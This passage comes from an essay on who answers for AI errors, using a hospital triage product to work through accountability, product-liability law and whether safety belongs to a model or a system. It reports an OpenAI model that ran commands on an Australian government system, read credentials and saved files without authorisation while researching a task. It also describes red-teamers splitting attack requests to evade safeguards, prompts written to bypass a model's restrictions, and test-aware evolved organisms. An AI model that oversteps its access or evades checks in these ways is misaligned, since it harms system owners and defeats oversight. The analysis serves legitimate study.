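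**Bearing consequences.** Lauwaert and Oimann think it would be absurd to hold today's AI systems responsible, because blame and punishment can't affect them physically or mentally. That standard may be too strict, since regulators fine companies, often effectively, even though a company has no feelings apart from those of its members. But a company has money and a licence to lose, and managers who will change its conduct to protect them. The model has nothing comparable. If an inspector bans it from the hospital, the hospital loses a tool and the integrator loses a customer. Retraining changes the model, but that no more holds it to account than repairing a lift holds the lift to account.

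The model therefore partly meets the first two conditions and fails the third. Any understanding and responsiveness it has came from its training, so the copy behind the bare interface has them too. If models ever became able to answer for what they do, it would be because they had such capacities and a forum was willing to hear them, and being part of an accountable hospital would provide neither.

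### A judgement that no member holds

The second premise has a separate problem when an organisation combines the outputs of several models. List and Pettit have argued since 2002 that a group can reach a judgement that none of its members holds. They started from a puzzle about courts with several judges, which the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called the doctrinal paradox.

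Suppose the integrator replaces its single model with three. A referral should go to the top of the list if and only if the condition may be life-threatening and emergency treatment would help. Each model casts logically consistent votes on the two premises and the conclusion.

| | May the condition be life-threatening? | Would emergency treatment help? | Should it go to the top? |
|---|---|---|---|
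| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the models accepts each premise, but a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the product counts votes on the conclusion, the patient waits. If it counts votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from the results, she goes to the top, even though two of the three models rejected that conclusion.

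Model 1 still agrees with that second result. Adding a third requirement, that no other service is already treating the patient, can remove even this support:

| | Life-threatening? | Would treatment help? | Not already in treatment? | Top? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

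Every model now votes against putting the patient at the top, but a product that follows the majority vote on each premise will put her there. This can't happen with only two premises. A model that rejects the conclusion must reject at least one premise, so three such models can cast at most three yes votes on the premises, and a majority for both premises requires four.

List and Pettit proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent set of votes, treats all voters alike, and settles every proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. If the propositions are connected as these are, the procedure will sometimes produce incomplete or inconsistent judgements. To avoid this, a group has to give up one of those features. A group that derives its conclusion from the premises gives up the last feature, so its conclusion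 can differ from its members' votes on it.

Every premise in the second table passed by two votes to one, so each yes vote was necessary for the result. All three models therefore helped cause the ranking, but none of them judged that the patient should go to the top. An engineer at the integrator decided to count votes on the premises, and that engineer can be asked why.

The paradox doesn't show that the three models together form an agent, because a short script could count the votes. It also doesn't apply when one model ranks the referrals alone. In that case, the hospital's judgement may be exactly the one the model produced. The argument for inheritance still fails, but only because the model can't answer for that judgement.

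### AI systems compared with companies

List thinks that some groups really are agents. He defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has other states representing how it would like them to be, and can act on both. He argues that companies, courts and states meet this definition, unlike the people who happen to be walking down a street. His reason is that social scientists can't explain what these organisations do without treating them as agents. Sophisticated AI systems can also meet the definition, and he suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system whose hardware is social.

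List compares the AI system with the whole company, so the comparison gives less support to inheritance than it might seem to. He holds that a group's actions are not automatically its members' actions, even though the group can't act unless some of them do. On his account, a member is responsible only for playing certain roles, such as carrying out the action knowingly and willingly, authorising it, or designing the organisation. Similarly, he says the people around an AI system may be responsible as its operators, owners or designers. He also notes that people make up a company, whereas they usually only build an AI system and set it running.

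List concludes that an AI system could in principle be responsible for its actions, because nothing about electronic hardware rules it out. He doesn't claim that existing systems are. He also warns against calling something responsible merely because there is nobody else to blame, since by that reasoning a hurricane could be responsible for the damage it does.

He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or else its legal representatives, can be held responsible. Money or insurance might have to back the arrangement. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality, and that an agreement to transfer liability can fill a gap only where there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible. The second objection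 is strong if the aim is to find someone who deserves blame, since signing a contract doesn't make a hospital guilty, but weaker if the aim is accountability, because a contract or licence can oblige the hospital to explain what its software did.

### Responsibility gaps

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody may be to blame for what some machines do. People are responsible only for what they can control. The manual for an ordinary machine describes how it will behave, which gives the operator control over it, and if it behaves differently the manufacturer is at fault. This doesn't hold for a machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower strands an executive for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. Nobody operated the lift badly, and its manufacturer couldn't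 have predicted what it would learn.

List uses a more exact definition of a responsibility gap from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap occurs when something that can act but can't bear responsibility does something for which nobody else is fully responsible, although a normal human who did the same thing would have been responsible.

Most language models in use today don't change their parameters as they work, so the lift is not a close match. But their outputs are still hard to predict, and that may be enough for Matthias's argument. The weaker step is from "nobody could have predicted this error" to "nobody is responsible". Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Similarly, the integrator of the referral product can't know which patient the model will rank too low, but if tests show 200 such errors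 in 10,000 referrals, it knows there will be some. It can be responsible for selling a product with that error rate. List also denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators, though he thinks gaps remain possible when everyone has been careful.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of technology. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues instead that the gaps exist and that some are welcome. In triage, for example, if two patients with equal claims need the last bed, it may be a relief that no clinician has to bear responsibility for the choice.

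This disagreement matters less for accountability. A forum needs someone who is obliged to explain what happened, and that person need not have controlled it, just as the minister did not control her junior official. Even if nobody were morally responsible for a particular ranking, the hospital could still have to tell the inspector why it bought the product, what tests it saw and what it has changed since.

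### Many hands, and the nearest pair

In other cases several people are at fault and outsiders can't tell who did what. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, named this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes how decisions pass through many offices and committees, and how the people who shaped them move on before the results appear.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, and nearly 200 people died. The crew member who should have closed the bow doors was asleep, nobody checked the doors, and the ship's design included no light to warn the captain that they were open. Lauwaert and Oimann treat this as a problem of many hands, because several people were responsible and it was difficult to work out each one's share. List, following Pettit, uses the same disaster to illustrate a responsibility gap. He thinks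 that even everyone's shares added together leave too little responsibility for so large a disaster, and that the remainder belongs to the company. The remedies differ because better records would help with the problem of many hands but wouldn't fill a gap. A forum that can call the company itself to account may not have to choose between the two readings, and Bovens notes that courts and regulators often target the company to avoid sorting out individual responsibility.

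The public and the press tend to blame an individual. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in her cases absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

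One of these cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who were used to monitoring it, reacted wrongly. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this aircraft. Elish adds that under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So a bad handover almost by definition counts as the pilot's failure.

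Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

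Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often this happens, and the operators in them did make mistakes. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. When the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong.

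In the referral product, the nearest human is the clinician. If she has thirty seconds for each ranking and sees only the model's output, she is signing her name to a result she has very little control over. The hospital could make her accountability fairer by giving her the referral letter, enough time to read it and the authority to overrule the product.

### The Medicare hearing

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into a non-public part of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model was in an internal training and evaluation environment, researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it ran commands on a government system, read internal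 files and credentials, and saved files of its own, all without authorisation. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

OpenAI learnt of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and apologised. The company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

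The inquiry met most of Bovens's conditions for accountability. Kwon explained that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Committee members asked why it hadn't gone straight to ministers, and he replied that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI may also face consequences. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government is considering whether the breach broke Australian law and whether to make companies report such incidents. The obligation to appear looks weaker, since Altman could stay away, but Bovens allows for informal obligations, and OpenAI had a strong interest in keeping the government's trust.

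The committee called the company to account through a senior officer who had not carried out the breach himself. This is roughly what Bovens calls hierarchical accountability, in which someone near the top answers to outsiders for everyone below. No low-level operator took the blame, contrary to the pattern Elish describes. Going by her own account, this may be because, as with the Therac-25, the story came out months later, after the company had investigated, and there was no equivalent of a pilot at the controls.

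Nobody expected the model to testify, but that is weak evidence about what models are capable of, because parliaments routinely hear from people. The questions are more informative, because many of them concerned the company's silence between August and September, which was a decision by people, not the model. Holding the model accountable for the breach would have left that part of the complaint unanswered.

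The committee could also easily decide whom to call, because OpenAI had trained the model, built the system around it and was running that system. In the hospital example, three organisations share those jobs. An inspector would probably start with the hospital, which treated the patient, but the hospital may not know why the model ranked her so low. The hospital could answer fully only if the integrator had to answer to the hospital, and the model developer to the integrator.

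## Liability: dividing responsibility between the model developer and the integrator

A patient who wants compensation for a bad ranking has to sue a specific defendant. She can usually sue for negligence, but she has to prove that the defendant was careless. That is hard when several organisations contributed to the software, so it matters whether she can rely on strict liability instead.

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if the maker took every reasonable precaution. As Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains, the injured person has to show only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product isn't defective just because it can hurt someone. A kitchen knife is defective if its blade flies off the handle, but not because it is sharp.

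The maker of a finished product is liable for defects in parts that other companies supplied. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), for example, California's Supreme Court held that a carmaker can't escape liability by tracing a defect to a supplier's part. But the maker of a part is generally not liable for defects in the finished product.

### When a component maker is liable

The standard American statement of the rule is section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1997). It makes the seller of a component liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

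1. The component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
2. The seller substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), after an accident at a microwave oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu's metal presses each had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. But the layout put an unloading robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. In 1996 McArthur Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. Another company had drawn up the layout to the factory owner's specifications, and Davis's own expert criticised the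 line, not the press. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. On appeal, the federal judges asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law recognised a special rule for component makers, and the court answered that it did.

The main reason for the rule is that a supplier liable for every product containing its parts would have to hire experts in each customer's business and second-guess the customer's designs. Under Section 5, therefore, a defect in the product doesn't imply a defect in the component. This remains true under the exception for substantial participation, where the supplier is liable for its part in designing the product and its component may not be defective.

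Under the Restatement's commentary, which the Tennessee court also adopted, a supplier can participate substantially by, for example, designing a component specially for the product or playing a large part in deciding which component the product needs. Building a part to the customer's specifications isn't enough, and neither is technical advice on its own. So a model developer that sells access through a standard interface and answers support questions probably hasn't participated substantially, but one that sends engineers to help the integrator decide how the product should rank referrals may have.

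It is less clear when a general-purpose model is defective in itself. In one case the Tennessee court relied on, a worker fell into an open pit that his employer had left around a furnace. The furnace wasn't defective, because it did its job of heating and holding metal. A model that can translate menus and rank referrals has no single job to judge it by. Its developer might compare it to a raw material, and American courts have often protected suppliers of raw materials. DuPont, for example, won a series of cases over jaw implants that another company had made with DuPont's Teflon. The comparison is weaker if the developer advertises its model's scores on medical exams, because the advertising gives hospitals a reason to rely on the model.

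Comparing copies of a model can help locate a fault. If the copy behind the bare interface also ranks a certain kind of patient too low, whatever reasonable instructions it receives, the fault is in the model. But every model makes some errors, and not every fault is a legal defect. Since all copies of a model are identical, its faults are normally faults of design. Under the Restatement, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk, so the patient might have to show that the developer could reasonably have trained a safer model. For design defects, "strict" liability in America can therefore be close to negligence.

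### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the component rule to a language model. Sewell Setzer, 14, had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google.

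On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, an American judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Conway therefore made no finding about what the app or Google had done.

The company argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Courts don't usually treat words or ideas as products, and they disagree about whether online platforms are. Judge Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks and of any way to exclude indecent content, but not for her claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The judge drew on a Florida trial court's decision that Lyft's app was a product for a claim that it had distracted a driver.

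The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this line is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He seems to be wrong about age checks, which one can assess without reading any conversations. His argument is stronger for another of Garcia's complaints, that the characters stuttered and said "uhm" like real people. Those mannerisms are a design choice, but they consist entirely of words the model produced. They are also harder to attribute than a missing age check, which is plainly a fault in the system, because a stutter could come from the model's training or from the prompt that sets up the character.

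The claim against Google depended on where the model came from. The app's founders had developed a language model, LaMDA, at Google. Google declined to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left in 2021 to start their own company. In August 2024 that company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders.

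Google said it had supplied no part of the app. Judge Conway agreed that Google wouldn't be a component maker if the founders had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. She also alleged that the app couldn't have existed without Google's cloud computing and specialised chips, and the judge accepted this allegation as support for substantial participation. Garcia identified the defect as the model's human-like manner, which she said led her son to read too much into its messages.

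The reliance on cloud computing is the weakest part of this reasoning. Under the Restatement's commentary, technical services alone don't amount to substantial participation, and the chips that run a model don't affect whether it talks like a person. The allegation that Google built the original model is much closer to what section 5 covers, though Google denied it. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it".

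Goldman worries that, after this ruling, any company that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for whatever harm follows. The order doesn't go that far. A developer could still argue that its model wasn't defective and that it took no part in the integration. But if a judge can't resolve those arguments until both sides have exchanged evidence, the developer has to pay for years of litigation first. That cost alone may make some developers more selective about their customers.

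The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the whole suit. They relied mainly on users' right to receive the chatbots' output rather than on the company's own right to speak. Judge Conway allowed them to invoke the users' right, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She quoted Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered in an earlier case whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company hands a decision to an AI tool. Goldman replies that strings of words are obviously speech and that the only sensible question is whose speech they are. On either view, the company's free-speech rights don't automatically cover the model's output. Whoever claims protection has to connect the words to a person or company that chose to express them, or to a listener with a right to hear them.

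The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The agreement covered the company, its founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit. So no jury decided whether the app was defective, and the component ruling remains one trial judge's view of what a plaintiff may allege.

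### AlienChat

In *Garcia*, the plaintiff sued both the app's maker and the company that she said had built the model. In the AlienChat case in Shanghai, the app's developers tried to blame the model, arguing that it came with the capacity for sexual content. They had connected the app to an overseas company's language model in 2023 and charged users for conversations with virtual companions. By the time the app shut down in April 2024, it had 116,000 registered users and had taken in 3.63 million yuan, which El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026) puts at about €445,000. Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them (29%), involving 141 of the users, as obscene.

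According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026), the developers' lawyers argued that the system prompts were meant only to make the characters livelier and more human, and that the content arose from private exchanges between users and the AI. The court found that the developers had written the prompts to get past the model's own restrictions, and that the output was highly controllable and predictable.

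That finding answers the defence well. The model must already have been able to write obscene text, since a prompt adds no parameters. But if it had also tended to write such text unprompted, the app's developers would have had no restrictions to get past. Like its prompts, the app's design encouraged obscene text, because it ranked the most popular characters and rewarded the users who created them.

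The developers lost their appeal on 3 December 2026. *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 扬子晚报, says the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court changed the offence from producing obscene material for profit to producing *and disseminating* it. The sentences stayed at four years for one developer and 18 months for the other. The first court had doubted that private chats between a user and a chatbot were dissemination in the usual sense.

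This was a criminal case about deliberate conduct, so it offers little guidance on an integrator who makes an honest mistake in a prompt. To convict the app's makers, the court also did not have to decide whether the model's developer had done anything wrong.

### The European Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces Europe's 1985 product liability law and expressly makes software a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the date from 9 December, which would have left a product first sold on that day covered by neither law.

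Under the Directive, software is a product however the customer gets it, so a cloud service counts. Legal 500 notes that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old law, that a newspaper wasn't defective for telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An integrator would have a weak argument that a ranking of patients is also just information, because medical software often harms patients only through the information it gives clinicians, and the Directive would have little effect on such software if that harm didn't count.

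The Directive defines a component as any item, tangible or intangible, that is integrated into a product or interconnected with it. A model on the developer's servers can therefore be a component of a product that the hospital opens in a browser. The integrator, as the product's manufacturer, is liable for damage from a defective component that it integrated or allowed others to integrate. The model developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the product defective. The patient can collect the full amount from either company, and no contract between the companies can reduce what they owe her.

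A component maker has a defence if it proves that the defect is due to the product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. This resembles section 5, with two differences. First, in Europe the developer has to prove that the product's design caused the defect, though the patient must first show that the model was defective. Second, the Directive has no separate rule for substantial participation. A developer that helped to design a bad product but supplied a sound model would be liable under the Directive only if it did enough to count as a manufacturer of the whole product.

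Updates can increase the integrator's liability. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, and "control" includes consenting to a supplier's updates. An integrator that signs up for automatic updates to the model may therefore be liable for a defect that the developer introduced later and the integrator never saw.

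The rules on evidence may help the patient more than any of this, since she can't inspect the prompt or the weights. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose the evidence they have. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. Breaching mandatory safety rules, such as the EU AI Act's duties for providers, can also create a presumption. The companies can rebut any of these presumptions.

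The Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If the integrator had used a model that a university published for anyone to download, the university wouldn't be liable, but Legal 500 points out that a manufacturer who builds such software into a commercial product still may be. The integrator would then have nobody to share the cost with. It is less clear whether the exclusion protects a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services, because supplying something for free can still be a commercial activity.

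A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. According to Mondaq, only Hungary had done so as of June 2026, though ten others, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published drafts. Until a country passes its law, a patient there normally can't sue a private company under the directive. Finland's draft leaves out the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, while Germany's and Sweden's keep it. That defence would matter to a model developer because some faults in models come to light only after millions of people have used them.

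### English law and the Law Commission's proposals

England still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European law and covers goods and electricity. According to SCL, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that the Act's strict liability typically applies to AI only when it is built into a tangible product. Pure software and most standalone AI services fall outside the Act.

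The referral product, which staff use through a browser, is therefore probably not covered. If a manufacturer installed the same software in a bedside monitor and the software made the monitor unsafe, the manufacturer could be strictly liable for the monitor under English law. The model developer probably still wouldn't be, because installing software in a machine doesn't turn the software into goods. Freshfields reports that the Law Commission doubts the producer of a software-only AI system could currently be liable under the Act.

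In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed changing this in *Product liability*. The proposals would extend the definition of "product" to software and AI systems, whether downloaded or supplied on a physical medium. They would also add a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with exceptional difficulties of evidence. The existing defences would remain, with some updates, and already include one for component makers much like the Directive's. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year, after which Parliament would have to legislate.

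For now, patients in England have to rely mostly on negligence claims. The taskforce thinks that developers of narrow, task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care, a description that fits the integrator. It expects developers of general-purpose models to be less exposed to liability when the harm comes from uses that were unforeseeable or that somebody else tested inadequately. Clinicians can be negligent if they fail to check the output.

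### The hospital example, with the fault in two places

Suppose a patient with diabetes has a heart attack that causes nausea but no chest pain. The first page of her referral letter describes the nausea, and the second lists her diabetes. The product puts her at the bottom of the list, the clinician approves the ranking, and the delay permanently damages her heart. A court values the harm at 300,000 in the local currency.

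**The fault is in the model.** The product sends both pages to the model, but the model treats the absence of chest pain as reassuring, even in patients with diabetes. The copy behind the bare interface makes the same mistake under any sensible instructions. We assume that the court finds this serious enough to be a defect.

The fault is in the integrator's settings. To save on fees, the integrator set the product to send the model only the first page of each letter. The model ranks the patient correctly when it gets both pages.

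| Law | Fault in the model | Fault in the settings |
|---|---|---|
| United States, under section 5 | Integrator and model developer | Integrator, plus the developer if it substantially participated |
| EU Directive | Integrator and model developer | Integrator |
| England today | Only those who were careless | Integrator, if careless, which seems likely |
| England, under the proposals | Probably integrator and model developer | Probably integrator |

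The American entries assume that the referral product legally counts as a product, which *Garcia* supports but doesn't settle. They would also change if the developer's engineers had recommended sending only one page, because the developer might then have to pay for its part in the design even though the model was sound. In California, AB 316 would bar the integrator from defending itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously.

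Under strict liability, the integrator is liable to the patient if the product is defective, and a defect in either the model or the settings makes it defective. The patient therefore doesn't have to find out which of the two was defective to claim against the integrator. If the model is sound and only the settings are defective, the model's developer normally owes the patient nothing.

The patient could be worse off under England's present law if the fault is in the model rather than in the settings. The integrator may have been careless if it never tested the product on patients with diabetes. If it tested thoroughly and the fault didn't show up, the patient would need to prove that the developer, the hospital or the clinician had been careless. A claim over the settings would be easier to prove, because a careful company would probably have foreseen that medical letters put important facts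 on the second page.

The hospital can be liable in negligence under any of these laws, for example if the clinician should have read the letter. American courts generally don't hold hospitals strictly liable for the products they use, because they regard hospitals as service providers. Under the Directive, a hospital could become a manufacturer if it substantially modified the product without the integrator's agreement. The customer with the bare interface is more exposed to liability. If it runs a clinic in the EU and writes its own program to rank referrals, it is a manufacturer under the Directive because it has developed a product for its own use.

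The company that pays the patient may not bear the final cost. SCL reports the taskforce's view that contracts will remain the main way of allocating AI risk within supply chains. Suppose the fault was in the model and the integrator paid the whole 300,000. If its contract capped the developer's liability at a year's fees of 40,000, and the national court upheld the cap, the integrator would lose 260,000 because of a fault it didn't create. If the developer is a small software company, the Directive expressly allows the integrator to waive its claim by contract, and the integrator then can't recover anything from the developer.

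### Proposals for new liability rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament debated whether to revive the idea in October 2026. Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law, while the centre-right said Europe needed less regulation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which people hold the manufacturer liable.

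Her comparison supports the EU's existing Directive better than it supports a new law, because the Directive already treats defective software much like a defective charger. A new law would matter more for losses the Directive doesn't cover, such as the earnings a job applicant loses when an AI system unfairly rejects her. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act mainly lets authorities supervise and fine companies, and it gives an injured patient no general right to compensation.

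Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would divide responsibility differently. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue the developers. A company that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many claims when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their system to serve a client, provided that they publish specified information about the model. If the fault were in the model, the patient in the hospital example could probably sue the model's developer under the AI LEAD Act, but under the RISE Act she might have to seek compensation from the clinician and the hospital instead.

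## Safety: whether it belongs to the model or to the system

Liability law determines who pays after a patient is harmed. The hospital would rather prevent the harm, and needs to know whether that takes a better model or a better product around the same model. Researchers give conflicting advice, partly because they disagree about whether safety is a property of a model at all.

### Safety as a property of the whole

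The best-known statement of the system view is *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents. She holds that safety emerges from the way a system's components, including its operators and managers, interact. One of her examples is a valve in an industrial plant. An inspector can find out how reliably the valve opens and closes, but can't tell from the valve alone whether the plant is safe. Leveson thinks even calling the valve safe is meaningless without saying how the plant uses it.

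Engineers can often predict an emergent property from the parts and their arrangement, as with Wimsatt's oscillator. But Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, warns that such predictions are right only most of the time, which is good enough for most products but not for safety-critical ones. When a system fails, investigators often find that one component did something unexpected and the others reacted badly.

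On this view, the hospital can measure the model's error rate, just as the inspector can test the valve. But whether 200 errors in 10,000 referrals is safe depends on what happens to the errors.

### What a model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) take a similar view of AI in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at the model alone. Their main reason is that a model lacks the context to tell harmful use from harmless use.

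Their first example is phishing, which means tricking people into opening a malicious link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email is usually ordinary, and might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives. To make a model refuse all phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails.

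Disinformation raises the same problem. A model that refused every request to write something false could still accurately summarise news stories for someone who then added a misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

The argument depends on two claims: that the harm often lies in what someone does with an output, and that a malicious user can leave the intended use out of the request. If both are true, better training won't solve the problem, because the conversation doesn't include the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The developer can only choose between refusing many harmless requests and granting some harmful ones.

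Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images of adults made without their consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person pictured consented. They added that many developers block all nude images anyway, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off. This correction makes their position less absolute than the title suggests, because a refusal trained into the model can work even without context if blocking the whole category of content is acceptable.

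A test from 2026 supports their argument about context. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a firm called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to make the product help attack software with known flaws. In ten sessions, the testers made some progress by splitting the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without revealing the target or the goal. Four of these sessions ended in a working attack, although a second, weaker model had to supply the critical steps. When the testers stated the goal, the safeguards blocked them.

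Those safeguards include filters outside the model, but a filter that reads the same conversation as the model lacks the same context. Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals avoid this problem. They recommend defences on the target's side, such as email scanners. They also recommend reviewing accounts that have made hundreds of requests, because a pattern of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request does.

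Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also exclude overreliance on flawed medical advice, where they think studying the model makes sense. The referral product is much closer to that case, because nobody is trying to trick it and the facts that matter are usually in the letter. Their argument therefore doesn't justify the hospital ignoring how well the model ranks patients.

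### Safety measures inside the model

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the setting where people use it. He considers blanket statements that rule out either option unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they say that training models to refuse requests for child abuse images is important. The remaining dispute is mostly about how many other cases are like that one. O'Keefe's claim is also about where to act, which is a different question from whether "safe" describes a model or a system, since a manufacturer can improve a valve without making any particular plant safe.

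Where a developer puts a safety measure determines which copies of the model it protects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that, in some tests, the new model responded worse than its predecessors to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website, claude.ai, and said it was working on a fix in training for future models. The prompt change doesn't reach customers who use the model through the API with their own system prompt, while the fix in training, if it works, will reach everyone who uses a later model.

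The best argument for putting safety measures in the model seems to be that a developer can train it once, while thousands of integrators would each have to build a safeguard, and some won't. But every customer then gets the same restriction. A model that avoids all talk of overdoses would hinder staff in an emergency department.

Another argument for starting with the model is that it may cause harm before anyone has built a product from it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, raises two objections to policies under which a company develops an AI system, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work.

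One is that tests don't reliably predict what an AI system will do after release. He cites an experiment in simulated evolution by the researcher Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Ofria tested each mutant in an isolated environment and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there, but they replicated quickly elsewhere.

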